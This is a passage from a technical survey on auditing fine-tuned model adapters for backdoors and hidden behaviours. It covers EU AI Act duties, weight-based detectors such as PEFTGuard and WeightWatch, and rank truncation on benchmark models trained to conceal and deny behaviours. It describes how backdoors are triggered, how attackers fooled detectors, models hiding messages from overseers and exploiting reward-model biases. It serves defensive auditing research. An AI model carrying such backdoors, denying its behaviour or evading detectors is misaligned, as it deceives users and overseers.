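Weights may therefore contain evidence that the data lacks. In Nief and colleagues' adapters with ranks below 64, the strongest singular direction in each matrix alone reproduced most of the effect. Most of this research concerns harmless preferences for animals, and it doesn't measure how often worse traits spread this way in practice. An auditor should still ask which model wrote the training data as well as what the data contains. Tools that trace ancestry through weights can't identify that model, because a student that learns from a teacher's text receives none of the teacher's weights.

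### Legal duties of someone who modifies a model

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on these duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

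Modifiers often cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model. When they can't, the European Commission instead uses a third of 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or about 3.3 × 10²². For models with systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP.

A LoRA run comes nowhere near either figure. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and a fairly large set of 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, used three times over. That makes 150 million tokens, so the estimate is

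6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁸) = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The lower threshold is about 4,600 times the compute estimated for the LoRA run. To reach it, the trainer would need nearly 700 billion tokens. That estimate is itself too high, because LoRA skips the part of the calculation that updates the frozen weights. Using the original model's own compute figure instead of the fixed threshold makes little difference. PPC Land reports that the least demanding of the Commission's eight example models took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, and a third of that is still about 3,500 times the estimate for the LoRA run.

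A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and take on the additional safety duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. It also notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission has based its enforcement on them since August 2026. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to the law firm Steptoe.

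Computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) objects that the threshold may miss modifications that use little computation but substantially alter a model's risks. Paxton-Fear's ten examples are an obvious case. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that a small adapter had changed a model significantly, but a publisher has little reason to expect this. Under separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions, a company that substantially modifies a system can become its provider however little computation it used. The AI Act usually doesn't guarantee an auditor that training records exist for an ordinary LoRA adapter, so a buyer who wants them should ask for them in the contract.

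## Screening adapters for backdoors from their weights

A website that hosts many thousands of adapters can't audit each one in full. Running an adapter takes a base model, computing time and some text, and ordinary text won't trigger a backdoor. Screening tools examine only the weights. They score each adapter by how closely its weights resemble those of adapters with known backdoors, and flag those with high scores. Auditors can use the flags to decide which adapters to examine first, but not to determine what an adapter does.

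Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) presented *PEFTGuard*, the first tool for detecting backdoors in PEFT adapters from their weights. They also released PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters that other researchers can use to test their tools.

### From an adapter file to a score

Most screening tools follow the same steps:

1. Train many adapters, some on clean data and some with backdoors.
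2. Compute ΔW for the chosen matrices in each layer.
3. Reduce each ΔW to a few statistics, listed in a fixed order.
4. Train a classifier to separate the clean adapters from the tampered ones by these numbers.
5. Set a threshold score, using adapters that played no part in step 4.
6. Test the classifier and the threshold on a further set of adapters.

PEFTGuard skips step 3 and gives its classifier all of ΔW. For Llama-2 7B, it stacks the differences for the query and value attention matrices from all 32 layers, which makes 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or about a billion numbers per adapter. The classifier, a small neural network, condenses these numbers and labels the adapter clean or backdoored.

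Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used only 20 numbers. Their tool takes the four attention matrices of a single layer (query, key, value and output) and computes five statistics for each:

- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the overall size of ΔW, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values;
- the concentration, which is σ₁ divided by the sum of all the singular values;
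- the entropy, −Σ p·log p, where each p is one singular value's share of that sum;
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

A matrix with singular values 5 and 1 has a size of √26, or about 5.10, a concentration of 5/6, or 0.83, and an entropy of 0.45. If both singular values are 5, the size is 7.07, the concentration 0.50 and the entropy 0.69. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoors to raise the concentration and lower the entropy. A backdoor often links one trigger to one response, and a single strong direction may be enough to make that link.

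Their classifier is a logistic regression. It puts the 20 numbers on a common scale, multiplies each by a learned coefficient, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If the scores of the clean and tampered adapters in step 5 don't overlap, they set the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest tampered score. For example, if the highest clean score is 0.30 and the lowest tampered score is 0.70, the threshold is 0.40. If the scores do overlap, they choose the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

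*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) keeps more detail than this but much less than PEFTGuard. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For each head, Z-PEFT computes 16 statistics each for the query difference, the value difference and their sum. The statistics include the eight largest singular values, the entropy and the stable rank. For Llama-2 7B, this gives 49,152 numbers per adapter, which also go into a logistic regression. For one set of 850 adapters, the statistics took up 164 megabytes, while PEFTGuard's input would have needed about 3.3 terabytes of memory.

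### Results on familiar attacks

The backdoor triggers in PADBench include a rare word, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and a biblical style of writing. When Sun and colleagues trained and tested PEFTGuard on the same kind of trigger, it classified between 98% and 100% of adapters correctly. On one dataset, training on 100 adapters was enough for 97% accuracy. Four older tools that run the model scored between 50% and 88% on a sentiment task where PEFTGuard scored at least 98%.

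Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate version of the 20-number tool for each of three models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They fitted each version on 400 clean and 100 tampered adapters and tested it on 50 of each. The tool classified all 300 test adapters correctly. However, the test backdoors used the same two triggers as the training backdoors, the word "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The adapters also changed only one layer of the model, whereas ordinary adapters usually change many.

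The backdoors in this experiment made the model write "HACKED", and this could sometimes be detected from the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues applied Llama's last multiplication to the strongest output direction of one matrix to see which words scored highest. For the most heavily poisoned adapters, a word from the "HACK" family ranked about fifth on average. For the most lightly poisoned ones, such words were usually missing from the top 20. The statistics could therefore flag adapters whose backdoor response an auditor couldn't identify this way.

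Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, separated backdoored adapters from clean ones with a single number per adapter. The adapters fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompts written to hijack a model. Each adapter changed 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. Lelle computed the size of each matrix's change, ΔW, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of the 196 results. The standard deviation was higher for all 30 backdoored adapters than for any of the four clean ones.

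However, the lowest tampered value (1.062 × 10⁻⁴) was less than 1% above the highest clean value (1.052 × 10⁻⁴). The four clean adapters alone varied by nearly 3%, so a larger clean sample might well have overlapped with the tampered one.

The two studies also differ on which statistics best reveal a backdoor. In Lelle's adapters, statistics based on size worked best, and most measures of concentration did little better than guessing. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each of their five statistics alone, size was the weakest in all three models. The best was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma.

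A likely reason is that all of Lelle's adapters learned the same task for the same number of steps, so a small increase in size stood out. The clean adapters in the other study came from eight datasets, and differences between tasks could easily hide such an increase. An auditor can't assume a statistic that works on one collection of adapters will work on another.

Most of the published tests of PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT, and all of those of the 20-number detector, also cover only attention matrices. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to adapters that change other matrices. In Lelle's adapters, tampering enlarged the feed-forward changes by 1.9–2.9% on average and the attention changes by only 0.4–1.4%.

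### New attacks, fine-tuning methods and models

An attacker can choose a trigger that the screening tool's developers never thought of. Sun and colleagues tested this by training PEFTGuard on one kind of trigger and testing it on another. They used four kinds, which gives 12 such pairings. In 11 of them, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The exception was a detector trained on adapters with sentence-structure triggers, which correctly classified 95% of the adapters with biblical-style triggers.

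Accuracy makes these results look slightly worse than they are. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In six pairings accuracy was exactly 50%, presumably because every adapter fell on the same side of the threshold, yet the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.85. The scores still partly separated tampered adapters from clean ones, but an auditor would have needed labelled examples of the new attack to find a threshold that did so.

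Training on several attacks at once helps. The table gives AUROC values for PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT on PADBench.

| Test | PEFTGuard | Z-PEFT |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack in training and test | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| One attack in training, another in the test (average) | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Three attacks in training, a fourth in the test (average) | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| AdaLoRA adapters, with none in training | 0.00 | 0.26 |

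Pitzalis and colleagues obtained the 0.84 for PEFTGuard after limiting its training to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data. Sun and colleagues had earlier averaged 0.96 on the same four attacks by changing the training method and combining three classifiers. Z-PEFT's main advantage is therefore its short training time of about half an hour.

Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a five-number version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. It averaged 0.48 when the attack was new, which is no better than guessing. It scored only 0.41 to 0.64 on three attacks it had trained on, so the attack being new can't be the main reason for the poor results. The detector uses only one layer, while PADBench adapters change many, which may also contribute.

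In a harder test, Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of datasets, attacks, ranks and fine-tuning methods, leaving out one combination at a time. One of the omitted attacks makes a model produce toxic text when it reads a particular odd word. Z-PEFT's AUROC on this attack was 0.635, compared with 1.000 when the training set included examples of it. The mixture still included another backdoor that produces toxic text, with a different trigger. Z-PEFT did better on adapters of an unfamiliar rank. When the mixture included that second backdoor at other ranks but not at rank 256, the AUROC on the rank-256 adapters was 0.887. In a separate test that used only that backdoor and left out one rank at a time, the AUROC was at least 0.96.

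PEFTGuard failed on AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, when it had trained only on ordinary LoRA adapters. Its AUROC was 0.000, which is worse than chance and means that every clean adapter got a higher backdoor score than every tampered one. After training on some AdaLoRA adapters, both tools detected backdoors in them perfectly. An adapter's configuration file normally names the method, so an auditor can avoid applying a detector to a method it has never been tested on.

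How well a statistic works also depends on the base model. When Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, the statistic that had separated the classes perfectly scored only 0.645. The best of 19 statistics scored 0.697. At a threshold that flagged none of the four clean adapters, it detected 9 of the 19 tampered ones.

The cause was the random seed, which sets an adapter's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Tampering shifted the statistic by about four times the clean adapters' standard deviation in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but by only a quarter of it in the larger model. Two adapters with different seeds could differ more than a clean and a tampered adapter with the same seed. Adding more clean adapters to the comparison wouldn't solve this, because they would show the same variation.

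Lelle also tried Llama 3.2 1B, where the original statistic scored 0.56 but four others separated the classes perfectly. The perfect scores are weak evidence because the test had only six adapters and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from. A meaningless statistic would separate six adapters perfectly, in one direction or the other, at least one time in ten.

Thresholds also depend on rank. On the smaller Qwen model, the statistic still worked at ranks 8 and 32 with a separate threshold for each, but the threshold for rank 16 missed every tampered adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the file and choose the matching threshold if someone has trained reference adapters at that rank.

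None of these tests involves an attacker who knows how the detector works. Sun and colleagues simulated one who could train a copy of PEFTGuard and alter finished adapters to fool it. Random alterations never succeeded, but alterations calculated from the copy did, and the strongest got every altered adapter past the detector. They also weakened the backdoors, which had worked on 99.9% of triggered inputs before and fewer than half afterward. Sun and colleagues regard this as a considerable drawback for the attacker, but a backdoor that works 40% of the time is still a serious problem for the person who downloads the adapter.

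### What a perfect score may measure

A classifier learns any difference between the clean and tampered adapters in its training set. If the two groups also differ in training data, settings or method, the classifier may be detecting those differences instead of the tampering.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, provides a clear case. Paul wanted to know whether the weights show what kind of behaviour an adapter's training rewarded, and whether they predict harm. The study used 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B:

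- Ten "healthy" adapters came from supervised fine-tuning on good answers.
- Fourteen came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Paul reversed the preferences, so that eight adapters learned to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones.
- Ten came from inserting a steering direction straight into the LoRA matrices, without training.
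- Four were left over from a pilot study.

For every ΔW, Paul measured its size, the spread of its singular values, and how closely its main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression then separated healthy adapters from the rest with an AUROC of 1.00 on 11 test adapters. But no healthy adapter came from DPO or steering, so the classifier could have achieved the same score by detecting supervised fine-tuning, whatever the adapters had learned.

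A second test supports this suspicion. Paul trained a classifier on healthy and DPO adapters and applied it to the steering adapters. Every steering adapter scored lower than every DPO adapter, giving an AUROC of 0.00. But the steering adapters are a poor test of harmful behaviour because they made the model produce gibberish. One automatic judge rated 99.4% of this output unsafe, while another, GPT-4o, rated none of 300 samples harmful.

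The two groups of DPO adapters allow a better-controlled comparison, because they shared a method and all their settings and differed only in which preferences Paul had reversed. The classifier again scored 1.00, but on only five test adapters, and random scores would do as well at least one time in ten. Stronger evidence comes from an analysis that used no labels. Paul found the direction along which the DPO adapters' full weight differences varied most, and the two groups separated along it. So among adapters trained with the same method, the weights probably contain information about what the training rewarded.

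The score's link to harm is weaker. Paul gave the models 330 harmful requests. Those trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of them on average, those trained to prefer unhelpful answers with 15.3%, and the healthy ones with 11.2%. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. But the healthy adapters all scored near 0.001 and the others, which were trained with DPO, scored near 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between healthy and DPO adapters. The adapters trained on unhelpful answers scored as high as the harmful ones, although they were only slightly more compliant than the healthy ones. To show that the score detects more than the use of DPO, a study would need to include healthy adapters trained with DPO to prefer helpful, harmless answers.

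Backdoor benchmarks can have the same weakness. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues name the eight datasets behind their clean adapters, but describe the tampered ones only by trigger and share of poisoned examples (1% to 5%). If the tampered adapters came from fewer datasets, the classifier could partly have learned to recognise those datasets. Lelle's adapters shared a task, a training set and all their settings, so differences in these can't explain that result. However, the clean adapters therefore represent only one task, while a public collection contains thousands.

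### Adapters that nobody may lawfully run

Sometimes an auditor can't test a suspect adapter by running it. People have fine-tuned image generators to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and generating images to check whether an adapter does this may be a crime. For the same reason, researchers can't build a collection of these adapters to train a detector on.

Adapter descriptions are a poor substitute for inspecting the weights. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examined the records of 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform and found detailed training information for only 21%. In July 2026 they proposed screening the weights instead, with a detector trained only on lawful material. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) used the apparent age of people in ordinary synthetic face pictures as a proxy for the child-related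 part of the problem, so the project needed no pictures of real children for this purpose.

For each adapter, they took the strongest output direction of ΔW in each of 16 matrices that connect the text prompt to the picture, and joined these into a list of 12,480 numbers. They chose output directions because these represent what the adapter adds to the picture, whereas input directions represent the cue that triggers it. Rescaling the adapter also leaves its directions unchanged. On 957 adapters in seven subject categories, output directions gave an average AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.822 for input directions and 0.850 for sizes alone.

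A classifier distinguished adapters trained on the faces of adults, youths and children with an AUROC of 0.993. Africa and colleagues took more care than most to rule out the training recipe as an explanation. They randomly varied each adapter's rank, learning rate and optimiser, then tried to predict these settings from the same directions and did no better than chance.

They also checked whether the classifier was recognising datasets instead of subjects. Two of their sources contained birds, so they trained a bird detector on one source and tested it on the other. The AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when both sources were in the training set. The detector could still recognise birds, but part of the higher score had come from features of the dataset. The age result avoids this problem because all the faces came from one dataset.

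A usable screening tool also has to avoid flagging irrelevant adapters. When Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 adapters for birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover, it assigned none of them to an age group with more than 70% confidence. Searching for unusual adapters without using labels identified the age adapters no better than guessing.

In another test, 60 adapters learned about age only in connection with a trigger word. The average AUROC fell to 0.83, but it was still 0.96 for the child category. An auditor using ordinary prompts could have missed what these adapters had learned.

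The detector has not been tested on the material it is meant to find. It recognises age, not sexual content, so it would presumably also flag an adapter that a parent had trained on family photographs. A moderator could use it to decide which adapters to refer to people with the legal authority to investigate, but not as proof of a crime. Each base model needs its own detector, and the method doesn't cover adapters that change only the part of the model that processes the prompt. Africa and colleagues report that two evasion techniques were moderately effective but withhold the details.

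### What a flag is worth when tampering is rare

Most tests of screening tools use roughly equal numbers of clean and tampered adapters, or more tampered ones. Tampered adapters are presumably rare on a public website, so a flag there is more likely to be a false positive than a flag in these tests.

Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters, 100 of which have backdoors, and a tool detects 99% of backdoors with a false positive rate of 1%. The tool flags 99 of the adapters with backdoors and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 9% of the 1,098 flagged adapters have a backdoor.

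The tool is still useful, because it has reduced 100,000 adapters to about 1,100 and missed only one backdoor. But if the site deleted everything the tool flagged, ten of every eleven deletions would be mistakes. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, since only one backdoor is left to find. The false positive rate makes nearly all the difference:

| False positive rate | Backdoors flagged | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
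|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

The published tests are too small to show which row a tool belongs in. If a tool raises no false alarms on *n* clean adapters, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got their perfect result on 50 clean test adapters per model, so the true rate could be as high as 6%, which would mean about 6,000 false alarms in the example. The 627 unrelated image adapters give a tighter limit of about 0.5%. To show a rate below 0.01%, a tester would need some 30,000 clean adapters, more than twice PADBench's total. Those adapters would also have to resemble the ones on the site in their variety of tasks, ranks and methods.

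The usual ways of setting a threshold ignore how rare backdoors are. When scores overlap, the 20-number detector's rule gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false positives. In the example, this means catching one more backdoor counts as much as avoiding 999 false alarms. Pitzalis and colleagues set their threshold using the true number of tampered adapters in the test set, which a real auditor wouldn't know. They present the resulting accuracy only as a measure of how well the scores separate the classes.

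A second check on the flagged adapters can remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 98 of the 99 backdoors and about 10 of the 999 clean adapters, so about 91% of the remaining flags would be right. Two tools that use similar statistics would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence. Lelle combined the weight statistic with a test that runs each adapter on a set of probe phrases. On the smaller Qwen model, when the probes were unlike the trigger, the probe test missed six tampered adapters, all of which the weight statistic caught. The probe test worked on the larger model, where the weight statistic had failed.

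Security companies have begun developing products for this kind of screening. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), published in November, announces a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. Because this is the vendor's own account of its method, a buyer should ask how many clean adapters the company tested and whether the test included attacks not used to develop the detector.

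## Tracing a weight difference to the behaviour it adds

An auditor who has both a suspicious adapter and its base model can look for the added behaviour by watching for inputs that activate the directions in which the weights changed most. The auditor can also cut the adapter down to its strongest directions and prompt the resulting model, or run the base and adapted models on the same text and compare their activations. Each method has worked well on some test models and badly on others.

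### Monitoring the directions that changed most

Zhong and Raghunathan built their tool, WeightWatch, on the idea that the strongest singular directions of ΔW correspond to what the model has newly learned. They give a simple case in which this has to be true. Suppose training keeps sending the same activation *v* into a matrix. Each training step then changes the matrix by some column vector times *v*ᵀ, whatever the training objective. The sum of these changes is also a column vector times *v*ᵀ, so ΔW has rank 1. Real training data are more varied, but a trigger that appears in hundreds of examples probably produces similar activations each time, and its effects could build up in a few directions.

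The tool works in four steps:

1. Compute ΔW for two matrices in each layer, the last one in the attention part and the last one in the feed-forward part. The outputs of these two matrices go straight into the vector that the layer passes on.
2. Apply SVD and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. After each layer, compute the cosine similarity between every token's activation and each of the layer's directions, and record the lowest and highest values.
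4. Repeat the comparison for each new input. If any token's similarity is outside the recorded range by more than 0.01, flag the input and widen the range to include the new value.

Suppose the similarity with one direction stayed between −0.12 and 0.15 over thousands of conversations, and a prompt containing a trigger raises it to 0.40. The tool flags the prompt without any prior information about the trigger or the meaning of the direction. But the range now extends to 0.40, so the tool may not flag a second prompt with the same trigger. The detection rates below are for triggers that have not appeared in earlier prompts.

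The more conversations the tool has recorded, the lower the upper limit on its false positive rate. If it has recorded *n* − 1 conversations and the next one comes from the same source, that conversation has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/*n* chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* ranges to check, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. WeightWatch ignores the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 40 directions in each of 29 layers, or 1,160 in total. It keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which doubles this to 2,320 ranges. With 45,000 recorded conversations, the chance of a false alarm on the next one is at most about 10%.

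The measured rates were far lower, presumably because many directions react to the same unusual conversations and because of the 0.01 margin. The table shows the results for models trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. "Completions flagged" is the share of triggered conversations that the tool flagged by the end of the model's reply.

| Fine-tuning method | Trigger | Completions flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
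|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four other types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word, or two words together | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Any one of several words | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | One secret string | 99.81% | 0.70% |

The false positive rate reached 1.3% for one of the reinforcement-learning models on 1,000 conversations from a collection that had not been used to set the tool's ranges.

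Common trigger words partly explain the weak LoRA result. Two of the three were "2024" and "OpenAI", which often appear in ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges probably already included the model's reaction to them. Zhong and Raghunathan trained a new model with three rare strings instead. The share of prompts flagged before the model began its reply rose from 27% to 53%, but the share of completions flagged rose only from 66.67% to 69.70%, so common trigger words can't be the whole reason. The new model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less clear.

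Detection also depends on how the backdoor was trained. Zhong and Raghunathan first trained their fully fine-tuned models on a small public dataset of uneven quality, which made the models incoherent. WeightWatch flagged 99% of completions for the single-word trigger, 56% for the combined trigger and 73% for the alternative words. After they wrote better training data, the figures rose to those in the table. A carelessly trained backdoor might therefore be harder to detect this way than a well-trained one.

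The 93.33% in the table is an average that includes models saved early in training. The backdoors started working reliably at around step 250, and from step 300 onwards the tool flagged every triggered completion. For the single-word trigger, it flagged every one even at step 100. Training had apparently changed how the weights responded to the trigger before the trigger reliably activated the backdoor.

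### Why weights helped where activations did not

Zhong and Raghunathan compared this with methods that use only activations, on one of the models with poisoned feedback. They took 313 harmful prompts, wrote a harmless prompt of similar form for each, and recorded the model's activations with and without the trigger. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, separated the triggered prompts when the data included all 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but failed when it included only ten. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would normally have no such prompts.

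They also built directions from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. These directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. A direction taken from ΔW cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger, whether or not they were harmful.

That direction was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. An auditor who examined only the strongest few would have missed it, although other directions might also have reacted to the trigger. Reinforcement learning had changed the model in many ways besides adding the backdoor, which may be why the backdoor's direction ranked so low.

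On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, BEAT, a black-box detector, caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 2%, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. BEAT's developers had reported better results using 100 short, ordinary prompts. The conversations in this test included users' attempts to get around the models' rules, and BEAT has trouble telling these attempts apart from planted triggers.

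### Topics a model was trained to forget

A backdoor trigger is usually a fixed string. To test the tool on something less specific, Zhong and Raghunathan used "unlearning", which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a topic. They tried to detect questions about the forgotten topic, and removed that topic from the conversations used to set the ranges.

WeightWatch flagged 91% of completions from a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% from one trained not to represent harmful content. It flagged only 36% from a third model, trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. False positive rates reached 1.79%, higher than in the backdoor tests. The directions can therefore respond to a whole topic, but an auditor can't assume that they will. Other researchers had trained the three models using different unlearning methods, so the third model's low rate could be due to the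 method, the topic or both.

### Auditing public models with WeightWatch

An auditor can also use WeightWatch to get an idea of what fine-tuning was about, by reading the conversations at the two ends of each direction's range. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the same million conversations through Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B, an open model whose training data are public. For each direction, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 read the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest, and described them in at most ten words. This produced between 1,000 and 1,250 descriptions per model, which the researchers searched for keywords.

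| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refusal" | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| "math" or "formula" | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| "step" | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| "emoji" | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| "politi-" (political, politics) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| "Midjourney" (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Qwen's political descriptions mostly concerned Chinese political essays. In all three models, some directions responded to people writing prompts for Midjourney, which nobody seems to have documented before.

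Many of the descriptions are much less informative. The word "multilingual" appears in about half of those for OLMo and Llama and two-thirds of those for Qwen. An auditor would have to sort through hundreds of descriptions to find one about emojis, and would probably search only for words that already seemed relevant.

Tests of the models' behaviour supported some of the findings. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen was the outlier in both tests, but OLMo used emojis more than four times as often as Llama, although OLMo had one emoji direction and Llama had two. A count of directions can suggest a behaviour to test, but it doesn't measure how strong the behaviour is.

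Zhong and Raghunathan reached a similar conclusion from OLMo's public training data. They sampled 3,000 examples from its fine-tuning datasets. Only about 0.1% concerned Midjourney, but the method found three directions for that topic and none for political content, which made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples. They suggest that training on a topic may not change the model's behaviour much. OLMo was trained on a good deal of mathematics, for example, but solved only 8.5% of a set of school word problems. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the method hard to refute, because a missing direction could mean either that the behaviour didn't change or that the method failed to find the change. Zhong and Raghunathan recommend checking the behaviour itself.

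This kind of audit can find only behaviour that appears in the sample. If none of the million conversations contains the trigger, no conversation at either end of a range will show the backdoor. When the tool monitors a model in use, the trigger should instead be absent from the recorded conversations, so that the tool reacts when someone first sends it. A company could therefore run WeightWatch on live traffic and catch a backdoor that its pre-release audit could not have found.

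An attacker who knows about the tool can evade it by reordering the model's internal values, as a publisher might do to disguise a parent model. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the reordering would make ΔW suspiciously large, so an auditor could detect it and try to undo it.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

In SVD rank truncation, a method from 2026, an auditor removes most of an adapter and then questions the model that remains. Its developers tried it on AuditBench, whose models have a hidden behaviour and are trained to deny it. They noticed that most matrices in one of the benchmark's adapters had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so a single direction dominated each matrix. They guessed that this direction produced the behaviour and that the weaker ones produced the denials. If so, deleting the weaker directions would leave a model that still had the behaviour but no longer denied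 it.

The procedure needs no training:

1. Compute ΔW for every matrix that the adapter changes.
2. Apply SVD and keep only the first term, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.
3. Add these rank-1 matrices to the base model.
4. Ask the resulting model 15 general questions that invite it to admit to unusual habits.
5. Give the 15 replies to an investigator, here GPT-5, which writes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

The developers scored the guesses as AuditBench does and repeated the whole experiment nine times.

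Truncation had the intended effect on one model, which gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When asked to confess a habit it would normally avoid mentioning, the full model said vaguely that it sometimes hedged too much. The truncated model said that it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by presenting it with different personas. It did not name Anthropic, but an auditor could have run the test.

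Across the benchmark, the method succeeded on 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents about their behaviour, but on only 18% to 38% of those trained on conversations that showed it. Its average success rate was higher than that of any AuditBench tool, none of which use the base model. Part of this advantage may come from the investigator, which was GPT-5 instead of AuditBench's usual Claude Haiku 4.5. The developers put the success rate of ordinary questioning on the conversation-trained models at about 40%, so truncation gave no improvement there.

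It did well on behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as agreeing with users' false statements or encouraging emotional attachment. It did badly on several that appear only in special situations, such as hiding messages in text that the model takes for training data. These are also the behaviours an auditor is least likely to discover by chatting with the model.

### Does the strongest direction hold the behaviour?

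The developers say that their explanation is unconfirmed and that they know of no strong theoretical reason why training would store two behaviours in separate singular directions. SVD always produces perpendicular directions, whether or not the behaviours correspond to perpendicular directions in the weights.

A small example shows how a hidden behaviour and the training to deny it can mix in one singular direction. Suppose the behaviour adds the output (1, 0) in response to the input (1, 0), and the denial training adds the output (0.6, 0.8) in response to the input (0, 1). Their sum, ΔW, has rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). Its singular values are about 1.26 and 0.63, so its stable rank is 1.25, within the range that the developers observed. But its strongest input direction is (0.71, 0.71), which weights both inputs equally, so truncating ΔW to rank 1 would keep an equal mixture of the behaviour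 and the denial. A low stable rank therefore doesn't show that the first direction contains only the behaviour.

The difference between the two groups of models may also come from how often they confessed before the denial training. The document-trained models confessed in 59% of tests and the conversation-trained ones in only 10.5%. Even if truncation completely removed the effect of the denial training, a conversation-trained model might still rarely confess.

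The document-trained models' adapters also have lower stable ranks, which might make it easier to separate the behaviour from the denials. The published results fit both explanations. Testing whether the truncated models still show the behaviour, as well as whether they admit to it, would help to distinguish between the explanations. Truncation would have removed the behaviour if a conversation-trained model no longer flattered users, but if the model still flattered them and couldn't report it, the questioning would have failed to reveal the behaviour.

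One direction is clearly not enough when fine-tuning has taught a model many things. The developers tried the method on a model trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model gives whole numbers a needless decimal place, as in "15.0 push-ups", because it has learned that reward models score this higher. The matrices in its adapter had much higher stable ranks than those from AuditBench.

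| Directions kept per matrix | Biases correctly identified in ten guesses | Did the investigator suspect reward models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

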